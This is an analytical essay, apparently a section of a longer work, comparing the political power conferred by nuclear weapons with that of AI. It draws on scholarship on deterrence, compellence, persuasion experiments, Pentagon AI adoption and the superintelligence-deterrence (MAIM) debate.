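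If authority depends on defence, a weapon that defeats every defence also threatens authority. Herz saw a precedent in gunpowder, and quoted the Italian poet Ariosto, who cursed it as a device of Beelzebub when it destroyed the foundations of chivalry. He also knew that the state's defensive shell had begun to crack before 1945, through economic blockade, ideological penetration and air raids. Benjamin Franklin had worried about attack from the air in 1783, when he saw a balloon go up over Paris and wondered what prince could afford enough troops to guard a whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Herz thought nuclear weapons bypassed the shell without needing to crack it.

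In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), Herz argued that the structure of international relations itself had changed. This is among the strongest claims anyone has made about the units that hold power, but it does not add a new kind of power. Herz thought sovereignty had always ultimately depended on military control of territory, and he feared for the state because a greater military force had appeared.

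Not everyone agreed that the bomb left states defenceless. Stirk contrasts Herz with the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought that nuclear weapons had much the same effect as giving defence the advantage over attack. Jervis's point makes sense if a government can protect people by deterring an attack as well as by stopping one. Herz was unwilling to call deterrence protection because it required each side to guess what the other believed about it, and he did not trust anyone to go on guessing correctly. The record so far favours Jervis, but Herz never said that war was certain.

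When Herz (1968) reconsidered his 1957 article in *The Territorial State Revisited*, the journal's editors announced that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas. He called the 1957 article somewhat rash and described signs of a "new territoriality". Intercontinental missiles, for example, had reduced each superpower's need for bases and forces on other countries' soil. Although these missiles had made the state's frontiers easier to cross, they had also given some states more control over their own land.

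By Stirk's account, Herz ended the 1968 article pessimistically. He thought it was almost too late for the new territoriality to develop, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than government above the level of the state. He had withdrawn his forecast that the territorial state was finished, but he had regained little confidence in its ability to protect anyone. The number of states has grown since he first wrote, which counts against the forecast, although Herz dismissed many of the new ones as synthetic and not viable.

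The American political scientist Daniel Deudney has continued Herz's argument. In the syllabus for his course *Nuclear Weapons & World Politics* (2021), he groups Herz's 1957 article with his own writing as "nuclear one worldism", and says that perhaps the most basic question is which political arrangements are consistent with security from nuclear weapons. Campbell Craig shares Deudney's belief that the present system of states is not consistent with that security, and gives a critical account of Deudney's answer in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*.

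According to Deudney's theory, as Craig presents it, weapons become more destructive over time, and at certain points existing states can no longer protect their citizens and have to grow. The industrial warfare of the Second World War overwhelmed countries the size of France or Germany and left the continent-sized United States and Soviet Union as the leading powers. On this view, nuclear missiles have made even continents too small, so only some form of government covering the whole planet could provide security.

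Deudney proposes that this government be what he calls a negarchy, a system in which governments and institutions restrain one another and no one is at the top. He rejects a world state of the familiar kind because people also need protection from their own rulers, and nobody could flee from a world state that turned tyrannical. He thinks a negarchy is feasible because a government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies. It would not need the armed forces and central command that ordinary states build up against one another, and so would lack the means to oppress people.

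Craig doubts that such an order could ever come about. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a government that disarmed while a rival cheated would be at the rival's mercy. He therefore thinks states would hand over their arsenals only to an authority strong enough to disarm everyone and keep them disarmed, and that authority would need exclusive control of war-making weapons. It would then be close to a state by Weber's definition, which is the outcome Deudney hoped to avoid.

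His main evidence comes from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was just starting its programme. American officials had drafted a plan to place atomic energy under an international agency. After revelations of Soviet spying, President Truman decided that the risk of cheating was too great, and the financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations. It would have let the Americans keep their bombs until inspection was complete and denied the Soviet Union a veto over punishing violators. Stalin believed that Americans would run the agency, and he rejected the plan. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had meanwhile concluded that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough.

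Craig expects the same thing to happen again. Deudney wants the new order to be liberal, but Craig thinks only the United States could set up such an order, so Russia and China would refuse to join. The members would then have to keep nuclear weapons and a central command to defend themselves against the states outside. They would rebuild the hierarchy that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary, and the world would still be divided between nuclear powers.

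This is a strong objection to Deudney's remedy but a much weaker one to his diagnosis. States may be both too small to protect people from nuclear war and unable to agree on anything larger, which is roughly what Craig believes. But Craig wants the great powers to compromise on a world state that none of them controls, and the failure of 1946 is discouraging for that plan too.

Neither proposal depends on the bomb being a new kind of power. Craig's world state would be an ordinary state on the largest possible scale. Collins says that his principles would apply to a world government as they do to any other organisation that uses force over a territory, and that such a government could overextend itself and break down.

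Deudney's negarchy would be harder to classify, because it would regulate the whole planet without the centre that Mann's definition of political power requires. If fear of nuclear weapons ever led people to build it, Mann might have to revise his definition to cover this form of organisation. So far, no nuclear-armed state has handed its arsenal to such a body.

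## What have nuclear weapons let states do?

If nuclear weapons gave their owners a new kind of power, those owners should have been able to get things from other states that earlier great powers could not. Most of the evidence concerns threats. Political scientists distinguish threats meant to prevent an act (deterrence) from threats meant to force one (compellence).

### Deterrence and compellence

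The United States tried nuclear deterrence during the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that he might send troops if the Americans would not join him in a peacekeeping force. The Americans raised the alert level of their nuclear forces, and the Soviet troops never came. However, Egypt's president had withdrawn his request for them, and nobody can be sure that Brezhnev would have sent them anyway. Successful deterrence is hard to prove because the evidence for it is that something did not happen.

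Statistics give a limited answer to this question. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in turning to violence. They also found that owning nuclear weapons made little difference to how often states got into crises.

The 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China is a good example of compellence. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) includes it in a list of nuclear threats. After fighting broke out that March, the Soviet Union wanted China to return to negotiations over the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not respond as Moscow wished. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real attack on those facilities, and China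 then agreed to talk.

Theorists have long thought compellence harder than deterrence. A government that gives in to a compellent threat usually has to retreat in public, whereas one that gives in to a deterrent threat does nothing and can claim it never planned to act. The government defending the status quo also tends to care more about the outcome, although the two sides may disagree about which of them is defending it. In 1962 the Americans saw Soviet missiles in Cuba as a dangerous change, while the Soviet Union could present them as protection for an allied government that the United States had already tried to overthrow.

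### Do threats from nuclear states work better?

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann made the best-known attempt to measure whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, they use a dataset of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded a change and threatened force, either verbally or through troop movements. Some threats came from several states at once, so the dataset contains 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

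Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. By that standard, threats from nuclear states did worse:

| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons | Success in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
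| All threats, after adjusting for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Target has no nuclear weapons, after adjusting for other factors | 24% | 40% |

After adjusting for factors such as conventional strength and the importance of the issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of nuclear and other challengers. The unadjusted figures therefore do not show that the bomb makes threats less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no nuclear advantage when they counted warheads, compared the two sides' arsenals or accepted partial compliance as success. Nuclear states were not noticeably bolder either, making a show of force in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for other states.

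Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to what challengers usually want. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a city intact or rescuing hostages. A government could threaten to destroy the other side's capital instead, but carrying out the threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps new enemies, and the issue is rarely important enough to the challenger to justify that. Britain could not get Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and American threats did not free the embassy hostages in Tehran in 1979. Neither Egypt nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but both could reasonably assume that they would not be attacked with them.

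Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons help states in crises. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the bomb*, found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against non-nuclear ones, and that these crises were shorter. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a larger arsenal helps even against another nuclear state. He reasons that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one, and its opponent is more likely to back down. In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

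The two camps counted different things. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal used a long-established catalogue of international crises, and about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and the catalogue lists an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had threatened the other. The catalogue also mixes victories won by threats with victories won by fighting. In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait by force after it rejected their ultimatum to leave.

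These faults are serious in a test of nuclear threats, but less serious if the question is only whether nuclear states tend to get their way. In addition, Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's result in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that it did not hold up under other reasonable choices of coding and statistical model.

Kroenig in turn attacked Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some of their supplementary results imply that weaker states are better at coercion, which he thought absurd enough to discredit the data. But weaker states may ask for less. Another post on the blog illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each group succeeds half the time. The strong states then gain three times as much.

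Sechser and Fuhrmann have a partial answer. Only 51 per cent of the nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers, so nuclear states were not picking the most important issues. But these figures don't measure how much each state demanded. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley raises the further difficulty that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build the bomb. Their threats might have failed even more often without it.

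Neither camp's statistics directly test nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser looked for nuclear signals in 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states and found none in 44. In a search of the whole period since 1945, they found only ten demands backed by an explicit or implied nuclear threat, in nine episodes. They count three as plausible successes: the American demand for Japan's surrender after Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis, and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969.

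Their 30 per cent success rate looks similar to the rate for threats by non-nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, but Downes and Glaser used different rules, and with only ten cases, one more or one fewer success would change the rate by ten percentage points. The choice of rules matters in the Sino-Soviet case, for example, which Sechser and Fuhrmann count as a failure because China complied only after some fighting, but recode as a success under a looser definition.

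Downes and Glaser also theorize that a large nuclear advantage should help when a threat takes the target by surprise, as it did Japan in 1945. In their theory, if both governments can see a nuclear threat coming, the one with less at stake will usually back out early. The disputes that continue are between two determined governments, and the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will give way. This is plausible, but Japan is a difficult case to learn from because the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima, and historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombings or the Soviet entry mattered more.

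The skeptics have the stronger case, at least on whether nuclear weapons let states make others obey, which is the question that matters for a theory of power. If the weapons did this dependably, eight decades of crises should offer clear examples. But the best cases are Japan's surrender in a war it had already nearly lost, an agreement to hold talks, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy also made concessions.

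Nuclear weapons may have given the United States more influence over its allies. It promised to defend West Germany with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, argues that American strategy in the 1960s was intended partly to reassure the West Germans so that they would not build their own bomb. West German restraint was a substantial concession, but the United States won it by offering protection, and that offer depended on an alliance and on troops stationed in Germany as well as on warheads. The offer also works only if allies believe it, and Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argue, in an essay summarised in the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), that allies in Europe and Asia are losing confidence in American protection.

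### The nuclear revolution

Many scholars think the main effect of nuclear weapons was to change what great powers needed to do to be safe. Their theory of the nuclear revolution starts from the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. When both sides have this ability, neither can win a nuclear war.

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis defines winning as ending up better off than if one had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting. Britain and France came out of the Second World War poorer and weaker, but better off than they would have been under Nazi domination, so it made sense for them to fight. After an all-out nuclear war, even the less damaged side would wish it had conceded. Jervis also stresses how quickly the destruction could come.

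Jervis was answering John Mueller, who thought that conventional weapons had already made great-power war unattractive. Jervis argued that countries sometimes win conventional wars quickly and with light losses, as Germany did in 1939 and 1940 and Israel did in 1967, and that without nuclear weapons some government would eventually convince itself that it could do the same. This seems right, because generals have often promised quick victories in conventional wars, and it is hard to imagine one promising the same in a nuclear war.

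*Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that criticize the theory, sets out its further implications. If neither side can win, extra missiles make no difference. Allies and strategic territory matter less, and challenging a rival is close to pointless because the defender will usually care more about the outcome. Nuclear-armed states should therefore have mostly stopped competing with one another.

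Nuclear-armed states have kept building weapons and seeking allies, which critics including Lieber and Press (2021) take as evidence against the theory of the nuclear revolution. *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* argues that these states are behaving sensibly, because a secure second strike is difficult to get and can be lost again. Better sensors, more accurate missiles and faster data processing, including artificial intelligence, can help an attacker find and destroy weapons that used to be safe. A small arsenal may also protect its owner in peacetime but endanger it in war, because the enemy then has a strong reason to destroy the weapons before anyone can launch them.

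American policy fits this argument better than it fits Jervis's. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, the United States has faced almost no danger of conquest since 1865, yet it spent more on nuclear weapons than any other country. Even after accepting equal numbers with the Soviet Union, it developed more accurate missiles and learned to track Soviet submarines and mobile launchers, which would have been of little use if it had accepted that it could never win.

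But the fact that governments competed does not prove that it was worthwhile. Jervis's theory is partly about what states could safely do without, and governments may spend enormous sums on such things. Ruiz and Preble (2026) make a version of this argument in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*. They argue that American planners mistake weapons suited to preventing an attack for tools that can extract concessions.

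Both sides, including all the critics in the review, accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. They disagree about whether other international rivalry should have faded too. Mann's classification fits either view. If Lieber and Press are right, nuclear weapons are the latest stage of ordinary military competition. If Jervis is right, they made military power much less usable between great powers, as Mann also thought, without giving their owners another kind of power in its place.

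### Ukraine, Israel and South Asia

Recent wars have tested both deterrence and compellence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it used implicit nuclear threats to coerce Ukraine and deter the West, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine*. Russia made many such threats. A German index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses to them had reached 257 pages by June 2023, according to Perkovich (2026) in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*.

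Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender, nor did they protect Russia's own nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents used drones hidden in trucks near Russian air bases to attack bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten of them. Russia had long maintained that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response, but it replied with 400 drones and 40 missiles, none of them nuclear.

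Russia's threats probably had more effect on NATO, whose members increased their military aid gradually and sent no armies to fight. Russia avoided attacking NATO territory, although it treated arms shipments as targets once they entered Ukraine. Both sides had other reasons for caution, but the risk of nuclear war was very likely one of the main ones.

Israel's experience resembles Russia's. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, yet Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis have all fired missiles at it. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran aimed at the Israeli reactor at Dimona. Israel's arsenal did not stop Iran from firing back, though some observers think, perhaps rightly, that Iran would have escaped the bombing if it had had nuclear weapons.

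The *Foreign Affairs* essay concludes from cases like these that nuclear deterrence "is not working", but its own discussion of NATO and Russia qualifies this broad claim. States also attacked nuclear powers during the Cold War. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. The attackers evidently judged that they would not provoke a nuclear reply. Now, however, a state without nuclear weapons can use cheap drones to destroy some of the aircraft that a nuclear power would use to deliver its weapons.

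India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their fighting in May 2025 is a better test of the nuclear revolution. After gunmen attacked civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan that it said militants were using, according to the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*. Both countries then launched missiles and drones at each other. The 88 hours of fighting also involved cyberattacks and naval manoeuvres, according to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*.

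Neither government said much about its nuclear weapons, and the United States helped to arrange a ceasefire. Strategists call this combination of nuclear caution and smaller wars the stability-instability paradox. If each side believes that the other will do almost anything to avoid nuclear war, both may feel safer fighting a limited conventional war.

India seems to have drawn that lesson. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, writes in *New doctrines, old dangers* (2026) that India can now claim a credible doctrine of "controlled escalation". Escalation may be harder to control than he suggests. *Threading the Needle* (2025) explains that a state using conventional force to coerce a nuclear rival has to do enough damage to succeed but not enough to provoke a nuclear response, and that these limits make military success harder. According to the Pakistani newspaper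 Dawn, many of Pakistan's important military sites lie close to the Indian border. A future war could therefore threaten the facilities that support its nuclear deterrent early on.

The fighting between India and Pakistan is evidence against the simplest version of the nuclear revolution theory, in which nuclear-armed states stop fighting each other. It fits better with the narrower claim that they avoid major war. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent Indian air strikes, though they may have ruled out an invasion. India's nuclear weapons have not compelled Pakistan to end the militant attacks that India blames on it. India had the same aim when it moved nuclear-capable missiles towards the border in 2001 and 2002.

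### Electricity, excavation and prestige

Nuclear technology has civilian uses, and governments once expected them to transform the economy. A reactor runs the chain reaction slowly and uses the heat to make steam, which turns a turbine. Reactors now supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, roughly half their share in the mid-1990s. They produce about as much as they ever have, but other sources have grown much faster. France, which built most of its reactors after the oil crisis of 1973, gets around two-thirds of its electricity from them.

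Engineers also tried to use nuclear explosions for civilian projects. The American programme, Project Plowshare, began in 1957 and considered using them to dig harbours and a second canal across Central America. In 1962 it detonated a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert, which moved about 12 million tons of earth and spread fallout across several states. Later tests released natural gas from rock, but the gas was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The programme ended in 1977. The Soviet Union continued until 1988 and carried out more than 120 such explosions, including some to create underground storage and put out fires at gas wells.

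Radioactivity and public opposition did much to end these projects, and ordinary explosives and drilling were usually cheaper once engineers counted the cost of safety. Arms control was another obstacle. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which made it almost impossible to dig large canals this way. Nobody could reliably tell a peaceful device from a weapon. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion, but that reassured few other governments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, makes no exception for peaceful explosions.

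Some governments wanted the bomb partly for prestige. Gavin argues that most of the countries that sought it after the war, including Britain, France, India and China, cared more about regional security or prestige than about the Cold War. In 1946, after a humiliating conversation with the American secretary of state, the British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on top.

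States that seek prestige through nuclear weapons do not always get it. India has tested nuclear weapons twice and still has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Germany and Japan became influential without building any. North Korea's weapons have made it harder to ignore, but they have not made other countries want to imitate it. South Africa improved its standing by dismantling its small arsenal around 1990, although the end of apartheid did far more for its reputation.

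Nuclear technology has given states some economic power, but not much. A company that owns a reactor sells the same electricity as one that owns a coal plant, and it depends on the same grid and customers. A country that exports reactors can gain more lasting influence, because the buyer may need its fuel, parts and engineers for decades. Russia has built long relationships this way with countries such as Turkey. This influence is valuable, but it comes from finance and supply contracts, as it does for exporters of other large machines.

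The effect on ideological power was probably greater. Beliefs about the bomb made it a symbol of national greatness for governments and a cause for protest movements. They also helped to create what scholars call the nuclear taboo, a strong sense that using the weapons would be wrong even when it might bring a military advantage. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Vladimir Putin came close to using tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and seems to have held back after advice from his own commanders and pressure from China and India. Fear of the consequences was surely part of the reason. To the extent that the taboo also mattered, nuclear technology gave rise to an ideological power that restrains the weapons' owners.

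## Does AI have more uses than nuclear technology?

Nuclear technology has two large uses, weapons and electricity, and several smaller ones, such as treating cancer and powering submarines. AI has far more uses, but a technology can be used everywhere without determining who wins a war or governs a country, so the comparison should also include how much power those uses give.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

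Economists call the steam engine, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, a category that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three criteria for such a technology: it has uses in many industries, it keeps improving, and it combines well with other innovations, so that its users invent things that make it more valuable.

Because of the third criterion, these technologies can take a long time to produce their benefits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the example of factory electrification. It saved factory owners little at first, and its benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained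 workers.

AI easily meets the first criterion. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. People do not yet use the models this widely, but nuclear technology never had anything like that potential.

AI has also kept improving. By the paper's dating, the breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that sorted photographs into categories. Ten years later, ChatGPT could write essays and computer code. AI has not been unusually fast by this measure, since the personal computer also took ten years to get from its breakthrough, the microprocessor of 1971, to a mass standard, the IBM PC of 1981.

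The third criterion is harder to check, because the most valuable complementary inventions may come late, as they did in factories. Some already exist, such as Google's automated tools that use language models to look for bugs in open-source software.

Nuclear technology does not qualify as a general-purpose technology, although it improved quickly. The first hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But the engineers of Project Plowshare found that civilians had no use for a bigger explosion. Reactors did reach the civilian economy, but only as one of many ways to generate electricity, and the general-purpose technology there is electricity.

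### AI in the four sources of power

Nuclear arsenals belong to two of Mann's four sources of power and have had side effects on the other two, while people already use AI directly in all four.

The most detailed evidence on AI's ideological power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

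AI seems to have beaten the debaters largely by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had been practising against it. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims made than on how many were accurate, and participants mostly could not spot the false ones.

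In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's effect on opinions mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. They could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. A single persuasive conversation falls far short of Mann's ideological power, which involves organisations that keep followers for years.

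AI companies, however, have weekly contact with their users, as churches do with their members. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Most of them presumably want help with something rather than beliefs to adopt, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for.

The number of users is also evidence of AI's economic reach, although a student who asks one question a week counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. The effects on jobs are uneven. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites figures for August 2026 from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were 29 per cent below those in the least exposed. Employment in AI-related roles had grown by 19 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, compared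 with 3 per cent in all other roles. Firms that had adopted AI were also hiring faster than firms that had not, though this may be because growing firms are quicker to try new tools.

The American armed forces use AI through GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025. It started with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The platform first offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok for 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

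Much of what an army's staff does on a chatbot platform such as GenAI.mil has little to do with the lethal violence at the core of Mann's military power. Project Maven is closer to that kind of power. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes it as an American programme to automate the analysis of drone video. GenAI.mil is still relevant, because armies depend on supply, planning and paperwork to concentrate their forces.

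The Pentagon also provides an example of AI's use in political power. Its officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Congress routinely uses such reports to supervise government departments, so they count as political power even when the department runs an army. If AI frees officials for other work, it slightly increases the state's infrastructural power. It could also weaken Congress's supervision if the officials stop thinking about what they send.

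By 2025, modern AI had spread much less in governments' assessments of individual citizens, where decisions are more consequential. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

### Is AI more like electricity or the bomb?

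Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine four years before ChatGPT was released. He distinguished munitions, whose purpose is to damage a target, from enabling technologies, which become part of many other things. He classed AI as an enabling technology because the same kind of image-recognition software can tag holiday photographs and sort drone footage.

He also argued that how organisations use a technology matters more than who invents it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for planes spotting targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

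Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, systems that each do one task, and expected these systems to matter most to armed forces for the next two decades. General models made that expectation outdated within a few years. They strengthen his main point, because one model can now draft a report, write code and generate arguments about policy.

He left open how fast military AI would spread. If armies could adapt commercial products, many countries would soon have it, but if the important applications came from secret defence research, the leading countries could stay ahead for longer. GenAI.mil runs on commercial models, which fits the first possibility for office work, though weapons may turn out differently.

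In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe criticise scholars for repeatedly comparing AI to electricity but then studying it as a narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They treat military effectiveness as the counterpart of economic productivity. If the parallel holds, AI should change armies the way electricity changed factories, with the largest gains coming after a long reorganisation.

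Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for the same reason. They distinguish inventing better models from developing products, and both from the slower process of people changing how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for AI, although they leave military AI out of their analysis. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and many turned against nuclear power because a country that has a reactor accident suffers much of the harm itself.

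GenAI.mil is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory because its number of users grew almost nineteenfold in six months inside one of the world's largest bureaucracies. But only about half a million of them were "power users" by September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). This is the difference they would expect between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

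The wider economy has mostly behaved as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is a normal technology but agreed with them about jobs. According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The fall in job postings suggests that this may not last, at least for people looking for their first job in an exposed occupation.

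Derek Thompson disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the danger of AI. They reply that their argument about slow adoption was not meant to cover misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They rely on better defences against attackers, such as using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids before criminals do. So even on their account, AI could do serious damage long before it transforms the economy.

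*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection, since AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still eventually do things that no earlier technology could.

The most developed comparison with nuclear strategy concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and Hendrycks and Khoja defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. These might include missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at that state's mercy.

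Rivals who foresaw this would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could attack its computers through the internet or bomb its data centres, which are too large and too hot to hide underground easily. The fear of sabotage might discourage every state from attempting such a project alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

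Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while under MAIM states threaten to stop an AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel "pedagogical" and say that their argument rests on the features of AI itself. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which show that states will sometimes attack a programme they fear. But Iran could not hit back as hard as the United States or China could.

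In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get far enough ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the lead could grow very quickly once AI systems can design their successors without human help.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to observe each other's progress well enough to know when to act. A government that guesses wrong might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that improvements in chips and algorithms would probably make any such deterrence arrangement temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they hope only to gain some years for states to agree on something more stable.

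The belief that AI could give one state a decisive lead may be dangerous even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn against an all-out race in which each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand coming second for a while.

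The central claim remains untested in 2026, because no state has been the only one to have superintelligence. The evidence on smaller leads favours the critics. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those the public can use. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research, so a short lead today does not refute it.

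### Breadth and decisiveness

People who compare AI with electricity are mostly talking about breadth, meaning the range of activities people use it for, while those who compare it with the bomb are mostly talking about decisiveness, meaning how far having it settles a conflict with someone who lacks it. A technology can have a lot of one and little of the other.

| Technology | Breadth | Decisiveness |
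|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very narrow | High in total war against an opponent without them, low in most other disputes |
| Electricity | Nearly universal | Low by itself, but modern armies and industries depend on it |
| AI in 2026 | Wide and growing | No clear case of AI settling a war |
| Superintelligence under one state's control | Presumably universal | Overwhelming, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right |

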